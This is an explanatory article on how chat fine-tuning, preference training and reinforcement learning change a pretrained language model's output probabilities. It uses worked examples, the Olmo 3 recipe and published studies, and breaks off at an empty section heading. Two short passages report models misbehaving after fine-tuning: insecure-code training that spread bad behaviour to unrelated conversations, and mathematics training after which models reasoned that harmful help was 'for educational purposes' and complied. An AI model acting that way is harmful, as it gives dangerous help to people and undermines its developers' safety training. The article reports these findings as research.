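# How chat fine-tuning changes what a pretrained language model is likely to say

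## What does a language model predict, and how is it turned into a chat model?

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude from these programs in two stages. They first train a model to continue documents of every kind, such as web pages, scientific papers and computer code, which produces a base model. They then train the same model further, on conversations and on judgments of its responses, until it answers as an assistant. This second stage is called post-training, and it produces a chat model. Both models generate text one piece at a time, but they assign different probabilities to the possible continuations.

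*Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online post-training textbook *The RLHF Book*, illustrates the difference with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue by asking for the capital of Germany, and then of Italy, while a chat model would answer that the capital is Paris. Another question is a reasonable prediction because bare questions on the web often appear in quizzes or worksheets, where more questions follow. The base model's continuation therefore doesn't show that it lacks the answer.

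*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how two models continued the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly named George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, then kept going, with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gave the dates of Bush's time in office and stopped.

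### Tokens, weights and the output distribution

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A few special tokens represent no text, including one that marks the end of a document. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. From the prompt and the weights, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary will come next. The sampling software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws the end-of-document token.

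Write x for the prompt, θ for the weights and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the tokens of a response y. The chain rule of probability turns the next-token probabilities into a probability for the whole response:

P(y | x, θ) = P(y₁ | x, θ) × P(y₂ | x, y₁, θ) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁, θ)

These probabilities, taken over all possible responses, make up the output distribution, P(response | prompt, weights).

The response "Paris." might consist of three tokens: the word, the full stop and the end marker. In an invented example, a base model gives them probabilities of 0.04, 0.5 and 0.1 after the question about France, which multiply to 0.002. A chat model gives them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.171. (Much of the chat model's remaining probability goes to longer answers that open with "The capital".) The response has become about 85 times as likely, although no token's probability rose even tenfold.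 In longer responses, modest changes per token multiply into very large changes in the probability of the whole response. Any particular long response is also improbable, since even a hundred tokens at 0.9 each give a product of about 0.00003. Comparisons between models therefore use ratios of probabilities or averages per token.

### What pretraining fits

Pretraining, the long first stage, sets the weights by a single measure of error, the cross-entropy loss. For each token of the training text, the training program takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and records its negative logarithm. The loss is the average over all N tokens:

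loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token t | earlier tokens, θ)

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Such training teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training text rather than put all its probability on the best guess. Suppose that after a certain phrase the text continues with "Paris" in 70% of cases and "Lyon" in 30%. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76. A model that gives them 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, which is the lowest possible. A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss the first time "Lyon" appeared.

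The two losses illustrate entropy and KL divergence, which recur in research on post-training. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution p is: H(p) = −Σ p log p. For the 70/30 split it is 0.61, and no model can achieve a lower loss than that, because the uncertainty is in the text. KL divergence measures how far a model's distribution q is from p: KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). For the overconfident model it is 0.15, the difference between 0.76 and 0.61. Cross-entropy, the training loss, is the sum of entropy and KL divergence. Training cannot change the entropy of the text, so it can lower the loss only by lowering the divergence, which reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal.

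KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping p and q in the example changes the result to 0.12. In the order that pretraining uses, the divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for something in the text approaches zero. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to give some probability to everything in its training text, including rare, clumsy and false continuations.

In practice, a language model does not fit its training text exactly. Almost every prompt longer than a few words is absent from that text, so the model has no frequencies to match and has to extend patterns from similar contexts. It also has to do this because it is far too small to store all the text. The larger Olmo 3 model, for example, has 32 billion weights and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens.

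### Temperature, and the likeliest response against a typical one

The text users see is often sampled from a modified version of the model's output distribution. Sampling software applies a temperature T, which raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. A split of 0.7 and 0.3 sharpens to 0.84 and 0.16 at T = 0.5 and flattens to 0.60 and 0.40 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Ettinger and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 during reinforcement learning. When they tested their finished chat models on most benchmarks, they sampled at 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens, with a combined probability of 0.95, so those scores reflect a sharper distribution than the one the weights define.

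Sharpening matters because the single most probable response can look nothing like a typical one. Imagine a hundred tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. The most probable sequence is a hundred heads, at about 3 in 10¹⁶, and in practice nobody will ever see it. A typical sequence has around 70 heads. Each particular sequence with exactly 70 is much less probable, about 3 in 10²⁷, but there are some 3 × 10²⁵ of them. (The negative logarithm of that small probability is 61, a hundred times the entropy of one toss. This holds generally: for long sequences of this kind, a typical sample has a negative log-probability close to the entropy of the whole distribution.)

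A response built by always choosing the most likely next token can be unlike anything the model produces at temperature 1. It may not even be the most probable response overall, because the most likely first token may have only unlikely continuations.

### From sample dialogues to InstructGPT

We can make an answer more likely under P(response | prompt, weights) by changing either the prompt or the weights. Users of GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, changed the prompt by writing a few worked examples before their question, and the model continued the pattern. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic placed sample dialogues between a person and a helpful assistant before the user's message, so that another helpful turn became a likely continuation. They also trained a model to give the same probabilities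 without the dialogues as it gave with them. Two other 2021 projects, FLAN at Google and T0 from the BigScience collaboration, changed the weights directly. Researchers on each project rewrote existing language datasets as plain instructions with answers and trained a single model on the whole collection. Each model could then follow instructions for kinds of tasks absent from this training. The RLHF Book places both projects among the origins of instruction tuning, now usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to give example responses a higher probability.

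InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in March 2022, added human judgments. Lambert (2026) treats its three steps as the canonical recipe in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University. OpenAI first fine-tuned a model on demonstrations that people had written. It then collected people's comparisons between responses and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. ChatGPT made it famous at the end of 2022, and the word "post-training" spread from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. Recipes have since grown longer. By Lambert's account, developers added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main step in 2025,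 and in 2026 laboratories began to train several specialist models and merge their skills into one.

### The chat template

A model takes in one string of tokens, with no separate channel for the user's words, so post-training uses a fixed format called a chat template to write each conversation as a string. The template marks the start and end of each turn with special tokens and labels the turn with a role. The system role is for the developer's instructions, the user role is for the person's messages, and the assistant role is for the model's responses.

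In a widely copied format derived from OpenAI's Chat Markup Language, each complete message consists of an opening marker, a role name, a line break, the text and a closing marker. For the question about France, the string starts with a "system" message containing an instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", followed by a "user" message containing "What is the capital of France?" The string ends with a third opening marker, the word "assistant" and a line break. A chat model continues from that point until it produces a closing marker. If the user asks something else, the software appends the answer and the new question in the same format and runs the model on the whole string.

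Once the prompt is wrapped this way, a list of quiz questions is no longer a good prediction, because in the post-training data a response to the user always follows the assistant label. The model still predicts the next token, but the prompt now marks the text as a kind of document in which questions get answers.

The markers have this effect only because of training, and Ettinger and colleagues found that it matters when they are introduced. In short trial runs, they added instruction data to the late part of base training, with and without the markers. The model scored 49.4 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, without the markers and 0 with them. It scored 46.0 with a template written in ordinary text, so the special tokens caused the collapse, not the conversation layout. Most of the drop occurred because the base model had started to emit the markers in its answers,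 and the scoring program could no longer extract the results. The team introduced the markers only at SFT.

### One recipe in full: Olmo 3

Most companies publish little about how they make their chat models. Olmo 3 is a useful example because the Allen Institute for AI released its data, code and intermediate models. The table shows how the 7-billion-weight model was turned into its chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct.

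| Stage | Amount of data | What training makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens | The next token of documents |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | The next token of selected documents, many of them synthetic |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | The next token of a mix with much longer documents |
| SFT with written-out reasoning | 45.4 billion tokens | Example responses that reason before they answer |
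| SFT for chat | 3.4 billion tokens, from 2.15 million prompts | Example responses that answer directly |
| Preference training (DPO) | About 260,000 prompts | The better of two responses, relative to the worse |
| Reinforcement learning | About 172,000 prompts | The model's own attempts that score well |

Web pages make up 76% of the pretraining tokens, scientific PDFs 14% and computer code 7%. Pretraining stopped slightly earlier for the 32-billion-weight model, at 5.5 trillion tokens, and its extension stage was longer, at 100 billion tokens.

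Midtraining makes the distinction between base and chat models less clear. About 6% of its tokens come from instruction datasets, including a version of FLAN, and about another 8% are worked-out chains of reasoning. The resulting model counts as a base model because the loss is still next-token prediction and the chat markers are absent, but it has already trained on many questions with answers. Comparing this model with its chat version misses whatever midtraining had already changed.

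Ettinger and colleagues started the chat model's SFT from a version they had already fine-tuned to write out its reasoning, rather than from the base model. In a test on an intermediate model, starting there raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. The resulting model's answers were brief and contained no leftover reasoning.

For preference training, the team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Many pairs contained one response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a range of models, and the team used the worst as the rejected response. Because the preferred responses tended to be longer, the team limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat portion of the data. DPO also keeps the model close to a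 reference model, which here was the model after SFT.

The last stage is largely reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program compares a math answer with the known solution, runs code against tests, or checks whether a response obeys constraints in the prompt. Open-ended chat responses can't be checked this way, so another language model scores them between 0 and 1. The team left out the usual penalty on KL divergence from the reference model, which lets the weights move more freely.

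The effect of each training stage depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the 7-billion-weight chat model scored 6.7 after SFT, 23.5 after DPO and 44.3 after reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares chat responses, DPO raised the score from 21.8 to 43.3, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 40.9.

The two SFT stages add about 49 billion tokens, under 1% of what came before, and Ettinger and colleagues put base training at over 90% of their total compute. Today's leading chat models don't follow these proportions. In his Cornell talk, Lambert showed estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis for the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI. In these estimates, the share spent on pretraining falls from 67% to 7% between early 2024 and late 2026, while the share spent on post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5%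 to 55%.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published the weights of the Olmo 3 base model and of the versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Unlike with closed models, anyone can run the same prompt through all four and see how the probability of each possible next token changes from stage to stage.

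## What does training on example conversations do to the probabilities?

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the loss of pretraining, the average negative log-probability of the next token, and changes the text. The training text now consists of conversations in the chat template, and only part of each conversation counts. Developers mask the user's tokens: the model still conditions on them, but its predictions of them add nothing to the loss. For a prompt x and an example response of n tokens, the loss is

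SFT loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, θ)

with the sum running over the response alone. The response normally includes the marker that closes the turn, so the model also learns where to stop. In longer conversations, according to the RLHF Book, some developers count only the last assistant turn and others count every assistant turn. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, is usually 10 to 100 times smaller than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, the peak rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁵.

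### One step on four tokens

A model computes a score called a logit, z, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The loss on a target token t is −log pₜ, and its gradient shows how the loss would change if each logit rose a little. The gradient is pₜ − 1 for the target's logit and pᵢ for the logit of every other token i. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the target's logit in proportion to 1 − pₜ and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability.

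Suppose that a base model considers four first tokens for a response, and that the example response begins with the third. A step of size 1 on the logits has this effect:

| Candidate | Probability before | Gradient | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.24 |
| Third (target) | 0.10 | −0.90 | +0.90 | 0.30 |
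| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.06 |

Each value in the last column is the starting probability times e to the power of the token's logit change, divided by the sum of these products, 0.82. The target's probability triples, and almost all of the increase comes from the token that was most likely at the start. The fourth token's probability rises slightly because its logit barely fell, while the logit of the initially most likely token fell a lot. A second step on the same example would raise the target's probability to 0.54 and a third to 0.69, with each step increasing the target's logit by less than the one before.

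If the examples give different responses to the same prompt, training moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies of those responses in the data, as in pretraining. But most prompts in an SFT dataset have only one response, and repeated passes over the data keep raising its probability towards 1.

Training pushes hardest on the target tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a low probability can mean two things. The model may be uncertain, in which case the example is informative. Or it may strongly favour a good alternative, while the example contains one writer's wording or an error. A target token with a probability of 0.10 gets a push of 0.90 in both cases, and in the second case the push can overwrite something useful that the model had already learned.

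*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) proposes a remedy called dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model already gives it. The push on the target becomes p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for a token at 0.10 and 0.25 for a token at 0.50. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) reports results on 1,000 mathematics problems from the same source as the training data but not used in training. Ordinary SFT reached 42.4% accuracy, DFT 50.8%, and a newer method, which also concentrates training on selected tokens, 51.8%. On four general benchmarks, however, DFT averaged 54.9%, below both ordinary SFT (55.9%) and the base model (56.1%). In chat training, DFT would presumably be slow to teach the closing marker of a turn, because it discounts improbable tokens and a base model gives that marker almost no probability.

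### How one update reaches other responses

The four-token example is a simplification, because real training can't set each logit separately. It changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. Training on one conversation therefore also changes the probabilities of responses to other prompts, even when neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of a single update into three factors:

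change in log P(response | other prompt) ≈ −η × A × K × G

Here η is the learning rate and G is the gradient from the table, the predicted probabilities minus the target. A accounts for the constraint that probabilities must add up to one. K measures how similar the two texts are by how far a weight change that moves the logits of one also moves the logits of the other. For example, in a network that recognises handwritten digits, training on a 4 also makes the label "4" more likely for pictures of a 9, because the two look alike.

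Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small language models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights, on 5,000 examples. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probability of various responses to 500 of the training prompts. The log-probability of the example response rose throughout, in one case from an average of about −130 to −90. A rise of 40 in log-probability makes a response about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as likely.

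The probability of rephrasings of the example response, which the model never trained on, rose a little at first and then fell. The same happened to the response that human raters had liked less, and even to an unrelated English sentence. Ren and Sutherland explain this by two opposing effects. Training on the example raises the probability of whatever resembles it, and ordinary English prose resembles it to some degree. But as the example becomes more likely, the gradient shrinks and this effect weakens, while any probability the example gains must still come from other responses. Text that resembles the example very little, such as the same words in random order, became less likely from the start.

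The probability of one kind of wrong answer, the example response to a different training question, kept rising. Training directly raises the probability of that response whenever its own question comes up, and some of the increase carries over to other prompts. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this measured rise is why fine-tuning can strengthen certain hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases that belong to another.

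Fine-tuning also changes the probabilities of the users' prompts, even though their tokens are masked from the loss. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala et al., 2025) compared base models with versions that had gone through ordinary SFT on 150,000 examples. The prompts were less likely after SFT, while the average log-probability per token of the example responses had hardly changed in two of the three model families plotted.

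This result may be compatible with the huge rise that Ren and Sutherland found, because the two studies trained and measured differently. Chatterjee and colleagues made a single pass over a large dataset and averaged over tokens, while Ren and Sutherland made several passes over a small one and summed over whole responses. A gain of 0.05 in log-probability per token would be hard to see in a plot of averages, but over 300 tokens it makes a response about 3 million times as likely.

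Chatterjee and colleagues also tried counting the prompt tokens in the loss. They trained 525 models, combining five base models and three datasets with different weights for prompts and responses. The usual choice, zero for prompts and one for responses, never gave the best average score. The best weights improved on it by 6.55% on average, but this figure is inflated because the team picked those weights on the same benchmarks it used to measure the gain. More surprisingly, models trained on the largest dataset improved on four of the five benchmarks, including a test of following instructions, even when only the prompts counted towards the loss.

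### Instruction following without instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the reverse experiment in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned two base models on the responses from LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, but left the instructions blank, so the training data didn't show which response belonged to which request. They call this response tuning. A judge model then compared the response-tuned models' answers with those of the same base models after ordinary SFT on LIMA. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

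| Change to the base model | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Response tuning | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| SFT on school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| SFT on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| SFT on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| SFT on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| SFT on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Response tuning, which trains a model on responses without their instructions, works because the base model already tends to rank the response that fits a request above others. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gives the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to a different instruction. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after supervised fine-tuning. The base model gives both responses tiny probabilities. Response tuning makes helpful answers more likely in general, and the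 model's existing ranking then favors the one that fits.

Hewitt and colleagues couldn't rule out that the Llama 2 base model had already trained on instructions, which might explain its results. But OLMo's results were much the same, and its developers had not deliberately included any instruction data. Many responses also begin by restating the question, but removing those openings left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged.

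An, Kim and Kim (2024) ran a similar experiment on newer base models in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They left out the user's turn and trained on an assistant marker followed by a response. Across three datasets, human evaluators accepted 84% of the answers from a model with 2 billion weights trained this way and 90% from one with 9 billion.

Leaving instructions out of training mattered more for detailed requests. On a benchmark that splits each request into separate requirements, a response-tuned Llama 3.1 8B met 69% of the requirements, compared with 77% after ordinary SFT. In one case, the prompt required keywords in brackets after each question, with semicolons between the keywords. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the question and separated them with commas.

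An and colleagues also mixed refusals into the training responses, again without the requests that had prompted them. The resulting models refused many unsafe requests, at rates approaching those of models trained on matched pairs, but they needed more examples to do so. The refusals explained which rule the request would break, so they contained a good deal of information about what to refuse. The models still had to apply those explanations to new requests without any training examples that paired a request with a refusal.

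The other rows of the table show models trained on a single task. When Hewitt and colleagues asked these models how the US states got their names, all but the chess model gave something like an ordinary answer, even the one trained only on poems. The trained format appeared mainly on prompts that resembled the training prompts, though it left small traces elsewhere. For example, models trained on school mathematics tended to end their answers with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in that dataset do.

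If such different kinds of training all produce instruction following, the change from the base distribution may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by writing a change by hand. They multiplied the base model's next-token probabilities by those of a tiny program with three rules:

P(token | text) = P_base(token | text) × P_rules(token | text) / Z

where Z rescales the products to add up to one. The first rule raises the score of the end-of-text token steadily as the response gets longer. The second changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example making "I" and the angle brackets of the template less likely. The third penalises any token that has already appeared in the response. Adding s to a token's score multiplies its probability by e to the power of s before rescaling, so the rules work in the same way as the logit changes in the four-token example, except that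 no training is involved.

With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its fine-tuned version, up from 2.4%. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule about endings, 14.3% without the repetition penalty and 16.3% without the 15 fixed changes. None of the rules depends on the content of a request. The result is still well short of parity. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the rules by trial and error on a separate set of prompts, and they considered only one of the three sample answers they printed really good. The rules get a base model to attempt an answer and finish it, which is much of what the judge model rewards when the alternative is a base model that rambles.

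### What the examples have in common

Poems and mathematics solutions have little in common, but in both datasets each example is a request followed by a fitting reply. A feature that every example shares pushes the weights in the same direction at every update, while the effects of features that vary between examples partly cancel out. This would explain why a model trained on any of these datasets so readily answers other kinds of requests. It also fits the exception, the model trained on chess games, which produced chess games whatever the prompt. Nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is part of the reason.

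*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives more direct evidence from 33 models with narrow fine-tuning. Other groups had trained 13 of them on material such as risky financial advice, and the researchers trained the other 20 on false facts, for example about baking. They compared each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, with those of the original model on the first five tokens of unrelated web pages. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When they amplified this difference and added it to a model's activations, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about high-growth stocks. Removing the difference made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and better at predicting other text. Mixing unrelated documents into the training data mostly prevented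 the effect, which the researchers attribute to content that all the fine-tuning examples share.

Character traits can also spread beyond the training task. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reviews experiments in which fine-tuning on insecure code made models behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Fine-tuning on outdated bird names, which are harmless in themselves, also shifted the identity a model presented. According to one study in the review, a change to the whole persona is easier for a model to learn than a change confined to the training task. These effects are probably weaker in ordinary chat training, where the subject changes with every example. But the examples in a chat dataset still share features such as tone, typical length and willingness to help, and by the same reasoning these should carry over to prompts of every kind.

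### One teacher in place of many writers

Many of these constants come from whoever wrote the responses. Soon after ChatGPT's release, the best open datasets contained around 10,000 examples written by people. The RLHF Book reports that large synthetic datasets, whose responses come from other language models, now work best on most tasks.

Fine-tuning on example conversations changes which probabilities minimize the loss. Pretraining text comes from a vast number of writers, and a base model minimizes its loss by matching how often they would write each continuation. If 10% of them would open an answer in a certain way, the best probability for that opening is 0.10. During fine-tuning, the best probability rises to 0.90 if all the responses come from one teacher model that opens 90% of its answers that way. How often other people would write that opening then affects its probability only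 through what remains of pretraining.

The temperature at which developers sample the teacher also affects the student's probabilities. If the teacher is split 70 to 30 between two openings, sampling it at a temperature of 0.5 produces them at about 84 to 16. A student that fits this data will produce the same 84 to 16 split at a temperature of 1, so its answers will vary less than the teacher's would at that temperature.

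Chat models have recognisable habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words of a response hardly reduced the accuracy, so much of the signal lies in the choice of words. The first token alone was enough for about 50% accuracy. They also found that models trained on another model's output pick up many of its habits.

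*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) shows that student models also reproduced their own teacher's grammatical patterns more than those of other candidate teachers, even after the researchers removed the teacher's format markers from the output. A chat model's style can thus depend more on the source of its SFT data than on its pretraining text.

### How far does the training carry over?

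A common claim about post-training is that SFT memorises its examples while reinforcement learning generalises. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the part about SFT in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from a teacher model, keeping only solutions with correct answers. After one pass over the data, the models were better at mathematics, little changed in coding and science, and worse at following instructions, as in earlier studies.

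With longer training, scores outside mathematics typically dipped, then recovered, and after eight passes through the data ended above those of the base model. For a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding benchmark and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions, although the training data contained only mathematics. The dip coincided with very long responses, because the model had learned to write at length before it had learned to use the extra length. Some reported failures of SFT to generalise are therefore due to stopping training too early.

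The data mattered at least as much. Another mathematics dataset, with lower-quality solutions, reduced the same model's coding score to 20.4%. Training on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 41.7%. The game has little mathematical content, so Ren and colleagues think the model learned procedures, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. Weaker base models given the same data gained little and mostly became wordier.

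*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) is more pessimistic. It breaks a model's predictions into the contributions of particular combinations of words. During SFT, the models mostly lost unreliable combinations and rarely gained reliable ones, and after a short useful phase they began to pick up unreliable ones again. This suggests stopping early, whereas Ren and colleagues recommend patience. Some of the disagreement may arise because long reasoning is harder to fit than short answers. Ren and colleagues did produce clear overfitting, but mainly when they trained for 16 passes over the data at a high learning rate that never decreased.

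The same mathematics training also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, even though the training data didn't cover such requests. The models would write out a justification in their reasoning, such as that the information was "for educational purposes", and then comply. When Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning from the training examples and kept the final solutions, safety declined much less.

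## What distribution do preference training and reinforcement learning aim at?

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write good responses. Preference training and reinforcement learning need only judgments of existing responses, and such judgments are often easier to collect. Many people who couldn't write a good summary can tell which of two is better. Developers convert the judgments into a number for each response, called the reward. They train the model to produce responses with high rewards without changing its outputs too much from those of the starting model. A one-line formula gives the output distribution that would best meet this goal.

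### From comparisons to rewards

Someone who compares two responses picks a winner but gives no scores. A popular way to infer scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the better response wins more often when the gap is larger:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

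where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how developers fit these scores. The reward model often starts as a copy of the SFT model, with an added layer that outputs one number for the whole response. Training minimises

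reward model loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

averaged over the comparisons. This is cross-entropy again, now applied to the choice of a winner. A gap of 1 in the right direction gives a loss of 0.31, and a gap of 1 in the wrong direction gives 1.31.

When a reward model is trained on comparisons, only the differences between its scores for responses to the same prompt affect the choices it predicts. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of those predictions, so the comparisons can't determine the overall level of the scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no reward model, because a program scores each answer, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

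### The objective and its optimum

If training maximised expected reward alone, the ideal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for distance from a reference model, which in RLHF is usually the SFT model. For a fixed prompt, the objective is

J = Σ P(y) r(y) − β × KL(P‖P_ref)

The sum runs over all possible responses y and gives the expected reward under the trained model's distribution P. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

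The trained model's distribution comes first in this KL divergence, whereas the text's distribution came first in pretraining. This order makes the penalty better at preventing strange text than at preserving variety. The penalty is large when the model produces text that the reference model would almost never produce, but small when the model abandons a response. For example, dropping a response with a probability of 0.10 and rescaling the rest gives a penalty of only −log 0.9, or 0.11.

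Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum by rewriting the objective. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J = −β Σ P(y) log [P(y) / (P_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The terms P_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one. Call their sum Z and divide each of them by it, which gives a proper distribution:

P*(y) = P_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

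J = β log Z − β × KL(P‖P*)

Training can't change Z, which depends only on the reference model and the rewards. At best, it can reduce the remaining divergence to zero, which happens only when P equals P*. Maximising reward with a KL penalty is therefore equivalent to matching P*.

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.2 |
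|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.0003 |
| Second | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

At β = 1, the rewards multiply the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing them by their sum, 2.15, gives the optimal distribution, which scores 0.77 on the objective. The unchanged reference distribution would score 0.50, and a model that always gave the third response would score −0.30, because its divergence penalty would exceed its reward. At β = 0.2, the multipliers are 1, 148 and about 22,000, so the third response gets nearly all the probability.

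No finite reward can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero. As Huang points out in *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model*, unwanted responses therefore become less likely but never impossible. The tuned model could still produce one if a prompt made it likely enough under the reference model.

### Reward as evidence

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the strength of the evidence for it and rescales the results. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference distribution as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior.

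The analogy is exact when the evidence either rules a response out or leaves its relative probability unchanged. If a developer wants a model that never curses, responses with a curse get a weight of 0 and all others get a weight of 1. The posterior is then the reference distribution conditioned on not cursing, and the remaining responses keep their old proportions. The developer could sample from it without any training by drawing responses from the reference model until one contains no curse.

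Discarding samples also works for graded rewards, if the software keeps each sample with probability exp((r − highest reward)/β). In the three-response example at β = 1, it keeps 14% of the samples of the first response, 37% of the second and all of the third. About 29% of all samples survive, in the proportions shown in the table. Training builds this distribution into the model's weights, so no samples need to be discarded.

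Korbak and colleagues argue that matching a distribution explains the success of RLHF better than maximising reward does. Maximising reward without the penalty makes text less fluent and less varied in many tasks, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning get results comparable to RLHF's. They add that even if the reward were perfect and one response were the best, we wouldn't want a model that produces only that response. A full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty.

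That last argument depends on what the model is for. If it has to make decisions, taking the best action seems better than sampling from several. If users want variety, developers could reward variety directly instead of relying on closeness to older text. A better defence of the penalty is that real rewards are imperfect, and the reference distribution contains information they miss.

The Bayesian reading has other limits. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of how the data arose determines how strongly the evidence counts, but here a developer sets that strength by choosing β. Halving β squares every factor exp(r(y)/β), as if each piece of evidence counted twice. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on such choices. Their account also doesn't explain why expected reward in Anthropic's experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the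 KL divergence. The evidence is also inconsistent, since annotators in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another only 72% of the time. The reading nevertheless supports the view that a chat model is a predictor conditioned on one character.

### Small gaps and tied rewards

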